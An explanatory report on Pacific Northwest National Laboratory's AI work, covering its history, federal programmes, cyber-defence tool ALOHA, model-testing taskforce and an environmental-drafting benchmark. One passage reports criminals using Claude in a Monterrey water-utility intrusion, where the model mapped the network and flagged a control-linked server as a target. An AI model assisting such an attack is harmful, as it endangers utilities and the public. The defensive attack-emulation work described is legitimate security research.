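# Richland, Washington and AI research at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory

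## The laboratory, the city and the federal AI programmes

Richland is a city in south-eastern Washington State, where the Yakima River joins the Columbia. The encyclopedia entry *Richland, Washington* gives its population at the 2020 census as 60,560. Richland forms the Tri-Cities with neighbouring Kennewick and Pasco. The largest employer there is Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), one of the 17 national laboratories of the US Department of Energy (DOE). DOE owns the laboratory, and Battelle, a non-profit research institute, runs it under contract. PNNL is best known for its work in chemistry, Earth science, nuclear materials and the electric grid, and its staff now use artificial intelligence (AI) in all these fields.

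### From plutonium works to national laboratory

Before the Second World War Richland was a farming village of 247 people, by HistoryLink's count. In 1943 the federal government chose the area for the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs. The site was remote, with a favourable climate, abundant water from the Columbia and available electricity, according to the City of Richland's *The Manhattan Project & Atomic Age*. (Electricity is also relevant to the city's present bid to host data centres, because a federal agency, the Bonneville Power Administration or BPA, sells the region's hydropower and runs most of its high-voltage lines.) About 1,500 residents of Richland and nearby settlements had between 30 and 90 days to leave, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. The Army also barred the Yakama, Umatilla, Nez Perce and Wanapum peoples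 from lands they had always used.

Hanford, the plant that replaced these communities, made plutonium on an industrial scale. Its workers irradiated uranium fuel in reactors beside the river, then dissolved the fuel in a series of chemical baths to extract tiny amounts of plutonium. Some of that plutonium went into the Trinity test device and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The Army and its contractor DuPont rebuilt Richland as a planned town for the plant's operators and their families, who numbered about 12,000 by 1944, according to the National Park Service. The federal government owned the whole town until 1958, when residents voted 2,932 to 724 to incorporate it as a city, according to HistoryLink.

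Richland still depended on a single product, plutonium, after it became self-governing. In the early 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, which then managed Hanford, worked with local leaders on a plan to change this. According to PNNL's *Origins of the Richland Campus*, the commission replaced Hanford's one main contractor, General Electric, with several, and required each winning bidder to invest in local business and research. Battelle bid for the research laboratories in 1964, offering to pay for new buildings in return for the right to use the laboratories for work unrelated to Hanford. The commission awarded it the contract on 4 January 1965. More than 2,200 General Electric employees moved to Battelle, according to PNNL's timeline, and the first private research contract followed in May. The right to take outside work partly explains why a plutonium plant's research arm came to study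 clouds, batteries and power lines.

PNNL now reports annual spending of $1.66 billion and a staff of 6,043. Deborah Gracio, who previously ran its national security research, has been director since October 2025.

### AI research from 2018 to the Center for AI

PNNL had worked on data analytics since the 1990s, and the programmes it joined at the end of the 2010s grew out of that work. PNNL's *Harnessing New Computing Tools to Solve Big Physics Problems* (2019) announced PhILMs, a $10 million, four-year centre led by the laboratory. Its partners were Sandia National Laboratories and four universities. PhILMs worked on deep learning, in which a neural network with many layers learns patterns from large amounts of data. Such a network can fit its data well and still make physically impossible predictions, so the PhILMs researchers built known physics into their networks. A common way to do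 this is to penalise the network during training whenever its output violates an equation that the real system must obey. PNNL later used physics-informed methods in its work on automated grid optimisation.

The second programme, ARIAA, was a centre for AI-focused architectures and algorithms. DOE set it up in October 2019 as a collaboration between PNNL, Sandia and the Georgia Institute of Technology, led by PNNL's Roberto Gioiosa, according to PNNL's *$5.5M from DOE funds new AI collaboration* (2019). Sandia Lab News reported that DOE's $5.5 million covered three years. ARIAA's researchers developed computer hardware and AI software together, an approach called "co-design", so that neither had to be adapted to a finished version of the other.

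By 2023 AI projects had spread across so many parts of the laboratory that they needed dedicated coordination, and PNNL created the Center for AI in December of that year. The centre, which PNNL (2024) calls a "virtual research hub", connects research teams across the laboratory. GeekWire reported at the launch that its purpose was to strengthen the laboratory's existing fields, not to produce a better chatbot. According to PNNL, the centre carries out AI research, trains and recruits staff, helps projects with computing access and governance, and manages partnerships with outside organisations. Court Corley, PNNL's chief scientist for AI, has directed the centre from the start. PNNL names Quentin Kreilmann, who works on AI strategy and adoption across the laboratory, as his deputy.

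The centre works on AI assurance, which means testing whether an AI system is accurate, secure and reliable enough for its intended use. This matters most where a wrong answer can do physical damage, as on the power grid. The security research includes ALOHA, a cyber tool for adversary emulation (re-enacting a known type of attack on a test system to find weaknesses), and work with the federal TRAINS taskforce on the national-security risks of AI models. PermitAI is a test bed for language models, AI systems that learn from text and produce it. DOE's policy office wants to use such models to speed up environmental permitting. Large projects can need an environmental impact statement, the report that US law requires before a federal agency approves a project with significant environmental effects.

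At a Washington conference in May 2026, Tom Grimes, chief scientist of PNNL's Generative AI Initiative, spoke about lessons from more than 50 projects. One of his examples, described in PNNL (2026), involved AI agents, which are language models that plan and take a series of actions with software tools. The Earth scientist Preston Spicer used agents to fetch and prepare ocean data, run a simulation, process the output and plot the results. PNNL reports that this "greatly accelerates" setting up ocean models, but gives no measured time saving.

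### From FASST to the Genesis Mission

A national laboratory's AI programme depends heavily on what the laboratory's owner, the Department of Energy (DOE), decides to fund, and DOE has had two ambitious plans in quick succession. The first was Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out its three main tasks: prepare the laboratories' large stores of scientific data for use in AI, build more energy-efficient AI supercomputers, and train foundation models for science. A foundation model is a large, general model that researchers can adapt to many specific tasks. DOE also wanted to study the safety and security of large AI systems.

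FASST needed money from Congress and did not get it. A Senate bill would have allocated $12 billion over five years, or $2.4 billion a year, according to *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) in the legislation database AGORA. The Senate energy committee approved the bill on 19 November 2024, the last action listed in the American Institute of Physics (AIP) record, *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). The bill then lapsed, and the initiative ended after the Biden administration left office.

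President Trump revived much of the idea by executive order on 24 November 2025, under the name Genesis Mission. PNNL's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) reproduces DOE's announcement. The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade by joining DOE's supercomputers, data, instruments and AI models in one research platform. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, leads it. It closely resembles FASST, down to the same 17 laboratories and roughly 40,000 scientists and technical staff. However, FASST promised help with clean energy, while the Genesis announcement refers to "energy dominance" through nuclear power, fusion and a modernised grid.

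An executive order can start a programme, but only Congress can appropriate money for it. The Department of Energy announced the first large sum, more than $320 million, on 10 December 2025 in *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). Much of this may not have been new money. The think tank IFP, in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, traces most of the mission's funding to DOE's regular annual appropriations, including work its Office of Science was already funding.

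In July 2026 the White House expanded the mission beyond DOE, bringing in more than 15 federal agencies with data, facilities and research awards (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The Department of Energy (2026) separately reported over $800 million in commitments from outside partners, part of it in computing credits and access to AI models rather than cash.

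### How the mission works, and PNNL's posts in it

PNNL's *Genesis Mission* divides the effort into five pillars: AI models and agents, data, computing and experimental facilities, national science and technology challenges, and partnerships with companies. The work covers DOE's civilian science and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. PNNL co-leads the models pillar on the mission's technical team.

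The Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, does most of the work on models. Its teams build software that many laboratories can reuse, for research on subjects as different as magnets and soil. According to the Department of Energy (DOE)'s *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), separate teams work on model evaluation, on safety and security, on agents, and on reasoning across different kinds of data. Others prepare data and set standards for it. DOE also wants ModCon to produce "self-improving" models. Corley is ModCon's deputy director, and his PNNL colleague Nathan Hodas co-leads its baseline AI research.

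The American Science Cloud (AmSC) is a shared computing service that is meant to give scientists access to these models. In DOE's design, a user logs in once, and the system checks what that person may see and how much computing time is available. The user can then find a dataset in a catalogue, choose a model, adapt it, and run it on a DOE supercomputer or on a commercial company's machines. Agents can carry out several of these steps in sequence. PNNL is responsible for the commercial part. Roger Cass leads the integration of private cloud providers, and Robert Rallo is its principal investigator. DOE also lists the laboratory's Center for Continuum Computing as one of the cloud's 17 initial infrastructure partners.

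That centre's director, Scott Godwin, described the difficulty in January 2026 in GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal AI Enters a 'Storming Phase' Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). PNNL alone has more than 500 environments with "edge" computing, meaning computers close to the instruments that produce the data, and different people run them under different procedures and security classifications. Genesis has to solve the same problem across all 17 laboratories. Godwin also wanted "assured" autonomy, because a system that runs experiments on its own has to be trustworthy before it can safely work fast. PNNL's automated laboratories are an early trial of this.

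### The awards of July 2026

Leadership posts give PNNL influence over the platform, but research money comes largely through competitions. DOE opened the first big competition in March 2026, offering $293 million. On 22 July, DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) named 278 winning projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4. PNNL (2026) counts 42 awards that involve its researchers. It leads 16 of these, nearly a fifth of the 87 led by national laboratories. Selection only opened negotiations, and DOE kept the right to withdraw before paying anything.

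PNNL's awards are for Phase I, a short trial in which each project receives $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, according to the Department of Energy (DOE) announcement *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026). The team has to design a research workflow that includes AI, show that it works, and measure quantitatively whether the AI gives a real advantage. The measurement must also address whether the approach could become a "transformative" capability that justifies a larger investment. DOE makes a go/no-go decision after six months, or nine if the team obtains an extension. Successful teams may then compete for Phase II awards of $6 million to $15 million over three years. DOE provisionally set 17 December 2026 as the deadline for Phase II proposals.

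The 16 PNNL-led projects cover a range of subjects. One will use AI to help tune quantum computers. Another applies AI to the turbulence that helps clouds produce rain, and a third will monitor molten salt nuclear reactors continuously. The project most relevant to the Richland area will combine decades of data and expert knowledge in one AI system to speed up nuclear waste cleanup, which the region needs because of Hanford's plutonium production. These are research plans, and the awards don't show whether AI will do any of the work better.

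### Budget and staff cuts

PNNL took on its Genesis work while cutting staff. In August 2025 the laboratory planned to eliminate 130 positions, 40 of them vacant, through attrition and voluntary departures, according to an internal memo reported in *DOE lab to slash 130 jobs as Trump budget cuts loom* (Marshall, 2025). The administration had asked Congress to cut the laboratory's budget by more than 30 per cent. An undisclosed number of layoffs followed in September. In November Battelle filed notice of 68 more, 42 of them in Richland. GeekWire found that the job titles included data scientists and cyber security researchers, whose skills an AI programme needs.

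Beaver (2026), in *PNNL faces deeper workforce cuts under proposed federal budget*, reports that PNNL lost an estimated 400 jobs in 2025. That is roughly consistent with PNNL's own figures of about 6,400 employees in 2024 and 6,043 now.

The administration's proposal for fiscal year 2027 would go further. It provides $619 million for PNNL, which is $157 million or 20 per cent less than the current budget. (The current figure is therefore about $776 million, less than half of the $1.66 billion that the laboratory spends in a year. The rest presumably comes from other sponsors and from money outside these DOE tables.) Beaver sets out the main changes by programme:

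| DOE programme | Proposed change at PNNL |
|---|---|
| Critical minerals and energy innovation, including renewables | down more than $94 million (81%) |
| Office of Science | down nearly $88 million (39%) |
| Office of Electricity | down nearly $5 million (9%) |
| Cybersecurity and energy security | down more than $4 million (27%) |
| Nuclear nonproliferation | up $43.5 million (22%) |
| Weapons activities | up nearly $0.8 million |

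Friends of PNNL, a local group that campaigns for the laboratory, extrapolated from the previous year's losses and estimated that such a budget could eliminate 1,000 or more jobs. But Congress decides the final budget, and Doug Ray, a former laboratory executive who speaks for the group, credited Washington State's delegation with softening the cuts proposed in 2025.

The same proposal favours the Genesis Mission, but the July awards are too small to fill a gap of this size. If all 16 PNNL-led projects receive the standard Phase I amounts, they will bring in between $8 million and $12 million over nine months, some of which may go to partner institutions. The proposal would also cut funding for subjects to which PNNL applies AI, including grid research, cyber security, and biological and environmental research, which would take the deepest cut at the Office of Science.

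## Security research and the testing of language models

The proposed 2027 budget would cut PNNL's work on cyber security, among other subjects. Attackers and defenders both now use commercial language models. PNNL has used one to re-enact cyberattacks, and the lab helps the federal government test new models for weapons risks. Its researchers have also measured how well AI agents draft environmental documents.

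### ALOHA and the model water plant

After a cyberattack, defenders usually receive a written account of what happened. To test whether new protections would stop the same attack, someone has to rebuild it and run it again. A complex attack can have 100 steps, according to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), and rebuilding one can take programmers weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. A company that has paid for this work has little incentive to share it with others that face the same threat.

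ALOHA (Agentic LLMs for Offensive Heuristic Automation) automates most of the job. Data scientist Loc Truong led the team that built it, and PNNL paid for it from its own generative AI research fund. ALOHA connects Anthropic's language model Claude to Caldera, an open-source program from the research organisation MITRE that runs simulated attacks.

Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* explains how ALOHA works. An analyst describes an attack in plain English, either one that has happened or one to prepare for. Claude expands the description into a detailed series of actions, and Caldera carries them out on an isolated test network. The PNNL team also wrote a "scaffold", software around the model that gives it ready-made tools for acting on computers. After each step, ALOHA checks whether the step had the intended effect and, if not, changes the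 next action and continues. With older tools, a person usually had to make these changes.

Defenders get most of the benefit from the replay. They run the attack once to see which weaknesses it exploits and which steps set off no alarm. Then they change the defences and run the same attack again, repeating this until it fails, which shows that the changes work against at least that attack.

PNNL tested ALOHA in the summer of 2025 on a model of a water treatment plant that reproduces both the computers and the physical process they control. The model is one of a set of test platforms that PNNL helps run for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps protect essential services from attack. The trial used Claude Sonnet 4 to reconstruct an attack with more than 100 steps. PNNL estimates that ALOHA did this in three hours instead of several weeks,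 according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*.

The three hours come from a real run, but the "weeks" are PNNL's estimate of how long such work normally takes, and neither organisation describes a human team rebuilding the same attack for comparison. Their accounts also differ slightly on what took three hours. Anthropic refers to reconstructing the attack, whereas PNNL refers to defending against it, which would include the replays. Neither gives a success rate over repeated runs or the number of weaknesses the exercise found and fixed. Truong wants other people to test ALOHA on different types of system next. His colleague Kristopher Willis told Axios that the team also plans to use it on newly discovered software flaws, to see how serious each one is and whether a proposed fix works.

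### Attackers with the same models

Willis competed in the finals of the hacking contest at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference, and says every team there used AI to help with its attacks. Criminals also use AI. In January 2026, in a case similar to PNNL's trial, unknown attackers broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. They used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the data they collected.

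Dragos, an industrial control system security company, examined more than 350 files from the intrusion, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attackers had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. While mapping the office network for them, Claude identified a server that linked that network to the utility's control systems and rated it a valuable target. The attackers' attempts to get into the server failed, and Dragos found no evidence that they reached the control systems. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from the water industry's security information centre, dates the Dragos report to 6 May.

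Dragos saw no new kind of attack in the case. The methods were already public, but AI made it possible to develop software in hours that would normally take days or weeks. PNNL estimates much the same gain for ALOHA, so present evidence suggests that the models help both attackers and defenders work faster. PNNL's trial does not show that defenders gain more.

Defenders have one advantage in that they can rehearse an attack before anyone attempts it. Dragos argues that firewalls, password changes and software updates will become less effective on their own, and that utilities also need to detect intruders who have already got in. ALOHA can test that detection by replaying attacks. But many utilities are small, and Marisa DeCillis, a PNNL cyber security adviser, said in PNNL (2024) that rural electricity providers may struggle to hire anyone with AI skills and may have to retrain their existing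 IT staff. ALOHA could reduce the expertise they need if they get it in a form they can run. So far PNNL's published results come from its own test facility.

### The federal ban on Claude

ALOHA depends on Anthropic's Claude, which the federal government tried to ban seven weeks after PNNL announced the project. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, a dispute unrelated to PNNL.

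The order did reach DOE, which owns PNNL. An NNSA spokesperson said that DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reported that federally funded laboratories were unsure whether they could keep using the model. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) named two DOE laboratories where staff had access to Claude, Lawrence Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley. On 3 March, Berkeley directed its staff to updated guidance (Van Every, 2026, *Anthropic/Claude Usage Update*). DOE did not answer when FedScoop asked about its plans to phase out Claude.

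PNNL does not appear to have said publicly whether it stopped using Claude. If it did, the interruption may well have been short. A federal judge in California paused the ban on 26 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026), though she gave the government seven days to appeal before her order took effect. Swift (2026) reported in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* that by 6 April federal workers were hearing that they could log in again.

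The same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) also records the government's concession that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. A federal appeals court has since upheld a parallel Pentagon designation made under a different law, so laboratories that work for the Pentagon still have reason to be cautious.

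### Weapons risk and the TRAINS taskforce

PNNL works on two separate connections between AI and weapons. One is the use of AI to detect nuclear proliferation, meaning attempts to acquire nuclear weapons or the technology for them. GeekWire listed this among the potential applications that the Center for AI might help with, but described no method and gave no results. (PNNL also applies AI to the analysis of weapons materials.)

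Another risk is that a language model could help someone build a weapon. Court Corley, who directs the centre, said in a 2024 interview with FedScoop (*Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wants to curb AI's worst side effects*) that national laboratories should evaluate whether models can expose information about chemical, biological and nuclear risks. According to Salem, NNSA began working with Anthropic in August 2025 on a tool to recognise when people seek nuclear weapons knowledge from AI for harmful purposes.

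The government does much of its testing for such risks through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set it up on 20 November 2024. Its founding members included the Defense Department, CISA, the National Institutes of Health, and DOE with ten of its laboratories, among them PNNL. According to PNNL (2024), the laboratory's representatives were Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, then head of its generative AI programme. Baweja said the taskforce would let experts evaluate models before deployment and find out whether people could use them for harm.

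The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, after the change of administration, and still convenes the TRAINS taskforce. A May 2026 update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* reports participants from more than 10 agencies. On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST (2026), developers often supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Members of TRAINS regularly give feedback on these evaluations and may take part in them.

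CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. The taskforce's contribution cannot be determined from CAISI's total. PNNL's share is even harder to judge from outside because the new agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

Cyber security has also had a separate process since June 2026, under an executive order that told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside can catch errors. The government then asks developers of models that meet the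 standard for up to 30 days' access before anyone else receives them. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). TRAINS was founded partly to cover cyber security, so its role there may shrink.

### DraftNEPABench: can AI draft an environmental impact statement?

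Corley also told FedScoop that PNNL had found "inherent biases and inherent security flaws" in nearly all AI systems. Such a general finding does little to help an agency decide whether a particular tool is good enough for a particular job. The agency needs a narrower form of AI assurance, a test that scores the tool on each of a set of realistic tasks. PNNL has published one for environmental permitting, called DraftNEPABench.

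PNNL built DraftNEPABench with OpenAI and presented it at a computing conference in San Jose in May 2026. The test is named after the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the law that requires environmental impact statements. It grew out of PermitAI, which began as a pilot project to collect past environmental reviews in one place. PermitAI's searchable collection now holds more than 140,000 documents, according to PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026).

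*DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, describes 102 drafting tasks that 19 experts prepared from 22 published environmental impact statements. In each task, the AI drafts one part of a statement, such as the section on water resources or noise. The original sections average 1,266 words and draw on about six reference documents. One task is to describe land use and views at Los Alamos National Laboratory in five paragraphs, including what the public can see of the site and how brightly it is lit at night. The instructions list the references, the required content and the criteria for a good draft.

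The researchers tested three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. The companies built these tools for programmers, but the tools also suit long documents because they can open files, search for information and revise their own output. Each agent made a plan, read the references, wrote a draft and checked it for completeness. For comparison, the researchers had the underlying models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) write the section without working as agents, using passages that a search program had retrieved from the references.

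#### Scores from the AI judges

Every task has its own marking guide. A draft scores 1 if it is seriously flawed or irrelevant, 3 if it is partly correct with some omissions, and 5 if it is fully correct and complete. The guides contain more than 350 criteria, which the researchers sorted into accuracy, clarity, structure and use of references.

Experts could not mark everything, so GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged each draft against the published section. Each agent wrote five drafts per task, and each judge marked every draft five times, which gave 7,650 marks per agent (102 tasks × 5 drafts × 5 marks × 3 judges). The table gives the average scores for the three agents and for GPT-5, the best of the models that did not work as agents.

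| System | GPT-5 as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Overall | Accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.44 | 4.04 | 3.76 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| Codex CLI | 3.04 | 3.65 | 3.10 | 3.27 | 2.92 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.74 | 3.16 | 2.80 | 2.90 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5, not as an agent | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.27 | 2.41 | 1.90 |

The overall score is the mean of the three judges' scores. For Claude Code it is (3.44 + 4.04 + 3.76) ÷ 3 = 3.75. (Codex CLI's published 3.27 differs by 0.01 from the mean of the rounded figures.)

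A model might favour its own drafts, and there is slight evidence of this here. Claude Code beat Codex CLI by 0.66 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, but by only about 0.4 with the other two judges. But all three judges ranked the agents in the same order, and GPT-5 put Claude Code above the agent that runs on GPT-5.

Accuracy matters most in a legal document, and the best accuracy score, 3.47, falls between "partly correct" and "mostly correct". Clarity scores were much higher. Claude Code scored 4.54, and even GPT-5 without an agent scored 4.11, though its accuracy was only 1.90. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a well-written draft is accurate.

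#### What the experts thought

Experts marked drafts for 25 of the tasks without knowing which agent had written each one. For each task, they saw only the draft that the AI judges had scored highest of each agent's five, so their marks reflect each agent's work near its best. The marker was usually the person who had written the task. As a check, the researchers had other experts mark 33 drafts. These outside experts were stricter on accuracy, but their marks were similar overall.

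The experts scored Claude Code at 4.10, Gemini CLI at 3.43 and Codex CLI at 3.19. They agreed with the AI judges about the best agent but reversed the order of the other two. The gap of 0.24 between Gemini CLI and Codex CLI could be due to chance, because there were only 25 tasks and scores varied considerably from task to task. Still, the reversal means that the AI judges are a weak guide to small differences between agents.

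In their comments, the experts judged several of Claude Code's drafts to be as good as the published text or better, though often too long. They found some of Codex CLI's drafts usable as they stood, but thought others would take more work to correct than to write without AI. The drafts were more reliable for simple descriptive sections, such as those on existing air quality, than for sections that required combining data from several sources or making analytical judgements.

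The test has weaknesses. Some of the published sections were out of date, so the AI judges could mark an agent down for finding newer information online. Web access could also have helped the agents unfairly, because the original statements are public and an agent might have found the text it was supposed to write. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria do not fully cover whether a draft would stand up in court.

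#### The "15 per cent" time saving

When OpenAI (2026) announced the partnership on 26 February, it said the 19 experts had found that coding agents could "potentially" save one to five hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15 per cent of drafting time. This estimate does not come from the benchmark paper. If five hours is 15 per cent of the drafting time, a subsection would normally take about 33 hours to draft.

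OpenAI does not describe timing experts as they drafted sections with and without an agent, so the figure is best read as the experts' estimate of what is possible. The paper reports that the agents took about 8 to 14 minutes per draft on average, but this excludes the hours a person would spend checking and correcting the draft.

The 15 per cent also applies only to drafting. OpenAI expects approval times for federally reviewed projects to fall eventually "from months to weeks". That would require far larger savings in the rest of the process, including technical studies and agency decisions. It also says the benchmark tasks were well specified and came with the relevant sources, unlike much real permitting work.

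OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released more capable models since these tests, so current agents may score higher than the 2025 tools did. PNNL could test current agents on the same 102 tasks. If it also timed the experts as they corrected the drafts, it could replace the 15 per cent estimate with a measurement.

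## Automated experiments and grid operation

Chemists can check an AI prediction about a new material by making the material and measuring it. PNNL and Microsoft did this in a search for battery materials that they announced in January 2024. Since then, PNNL has moved on to AI agents that help choose experiments and robots that carry them out. It has also joined a project to build an AI model for power grid operators.

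### The search for a battery material

The partners were looking for a solid electrolyte. An electrolyte carries ions (charged atoms) between a battery's two electrodes, and in most lithium batteries it is a flammable liquid. A solid could be safer, but few solids let ions through fast enough. Microsoft's *Unlocking a new era for scientific discovery with AI* (2024) said that AI was shortening such searches "from years to weeks to just days". Microsoft did the computing and paid for PNNL's laboratory work.

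Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing*. The team chose 54 elements, took known crystal structures from a database and replaced their atoms with others of the same charge. This produced 32.6 million hypothetical materials. The team ran the fastest tests first, so that only the most promising candidates needed slow calculations.

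| Step | What a candidate needed to pass | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting list | | 32,598,079 |
| Stability | AI predicts a stable crystal, the best one for that composition | 589,609 |
| Basic suitability | Enough lithium, and AI predicts that it blocks electrons | 8,795 |
| Voltage | AI predicts that it tolerates at least the range from 1 to 3 volts | 583 |
| Ion movement | Physics calculations confirm stability, and simulated lithium ions move easily | 147 |
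| Practical use | No costly elements, and neither too stiff nor too dense | 23 |

The main AI model was M3GNet, a neural network that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. The team trained it on 317,489 structures with results from quantum calculations. M3GNet approximates those calculations and runs several orders of magnitude faster. Because its predictions contain some error, the team rechecked the later candidates with density functional theory, a standard method for calculating how electrons behave in a material. The whole screening took less than 80 hours on about 1,000 virtual machines. Of the 23 materials left, 18 had compositions that nobody had reported.

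#### What PNNL made and measured

PNNL's chemists tried to make four chlorides of the metal yttrium. Three had passed every filter, and the fourth was a predicted new crystal form of a known compound. Three of the four attempts produced the familiar form of that compound. Only Na₂LiYCl₆, which contains both sodium and lithium, matched its predicted structure. It was also the closest of the four to full stability in the calculations, though four cases are too few to show a pattern.

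At 100 °C, the new material had a conductivity of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ siemens per centimetre, compared with 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ for the version with sodium and no lithium. Chen and colleagues call this an improvement of "more than two orders of magnitude", but the two figures differ by a factor of about 37.

The screening found a new compound that conducts ions, but the simulations greatly overestimated its conductivity. They predicted 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ at room temperature, about 55 times the value that PNNL measured at 100 °C. Ions move more easily in a hot material, so the gap at room temperature must be even wider.

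Reuters' *Microsoft, US lab use AI to speed search for new battery materials* reported that the discovery could lead to batteries with 70 per cent less lithium. That figure probably comes from the new compound, in which sodium replaces two of every three lithium atoms. If so, it describes the electrolyte and not the whole battery, since the electrodes may also contain lithium.

PNNL built a working prototype battery about six months after it started trying to make the material, according to Science News Explores' *Artificial intelligence helped design a new type of battery*. The paper gives no results for the prototype, such as how much energy it stored or how many times it could be recharged. Six months is quick for this kind of work, but much longer than the 80 hours of computing.

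Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most known solid electrolytes would have failed the filters, mainly because the voltage test was so strict. The search also covered only perfectly ordered crystals, but many of the best lithium conductors are disordered.

PNNL later used AI in its battery research to choose laboratory experiments as well as calculations. In a study of flow batteries, which pump liquid electrolytes through a central stack, researchers found a good mixture of solvents after narrowing the search to less than 10 per cent of the possible combinations, according to PNNL (2024). The partnership with Microsoft continues, and by August 2026 the two were using Microsoft Discovery to develop models that identify energy storage materials and help design microbes, according to PNNL (2026).

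### AMP2, a robotic laboratory for microbes

Microbes make fuels, medicines and industrial chemicals, and some can extract metals from rock. Many useful species die in oxygen, so they are awkward to study by hand. PNNL's Anaerobic Microbial Phenotyping Platform (AMP2) keeps the whole experiment inside sealed, oxygen-free chambers. Phenotyping means measuring an organism's observable traits, such as how fast it grows and which temperature suits it.

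AMP2 occupies an 1,800-square-foot room in the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory (EMSL), a DOE research facility on the PNNL campus that outside scientists can apply to use. The Boston company Ginkgo Bioworks built the platform under a $4.66 million contract, according to the company's *Accelerating Microbial Research for the Bioeconomy with the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory* (2025). Energy Secretary Chris Wright commissioned it on 4 December 2025, and it began operating the following month.

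The platform has 14 robots serving 18 instruments, according to SynBioBeta's *Biomanufacturing Scale Up*. Robotic arms carry plates of microbes along a track between stations. The stations can insert new DNA into cells, grow the cells, prepare samples and measure the results, according to EMSL's *Anaerobic Microbial Phenotyping Platform (AMP2)*. In a conventional laboratory, these steps often take place in separate rooms.

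AI links the steps. It can have a plate taken out of the incubator and tested, then use the result to change the temperature, acidity or food for the next round. *AI takes center stage in PNNL's new biotech lab* (Visick, 2025) describes three ways of running the platform. Scientists can design the experiment themselves and leave only the handling to robots, approve each change the AI proposes, or let the AI work alone until it reaches a set point. In every case, automation engineers run and maintain the equipment, according to *Department of Energy, PNNL Partner to Power the Nation's Bioeconomy* (Rickey).

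#### How AI can choose the next 300 experiments

In a separate PNNL project on using AI to choose experiments, microbiologist Bram Stone and computational scientist Joonhoon Kim adapted BacterAI, an open-source program from the University of Michigan. The original program considered only whether an ingredient was present or absent. Their version varies the amount of each ingredient in small steps and simulates the effect until it predicts that the microbe will stop growing. Real experiments then focus on amounts near that point.

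In the planned cycle (PNNL, 2026), Stone enters 13 variables, and the AI selects 300 of the many thousands of experiments they make possible. A robot prepares 12 plates with 96 tiny wells each. Every plate holds 25 experiments in triplicate, plus controls. The microbes grow for two days, the results go back to the AI, and 18 minutes later it proposes another 300 experiments.

Stone expects the system to run about 900 experiments a week. Earlier research suggests that 10,000 to 20,000 experiments are enough to describe how one microbe behaves, which would take 11 to 22 weeks at that rate. In each cycle, growth takes two days and the AI's analysis takes 18 minutes, so even a much faster model would save little time. These were still planned rates in March 2026, when the team had not yet connected the AI to the robot.

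### OPAL and its first results

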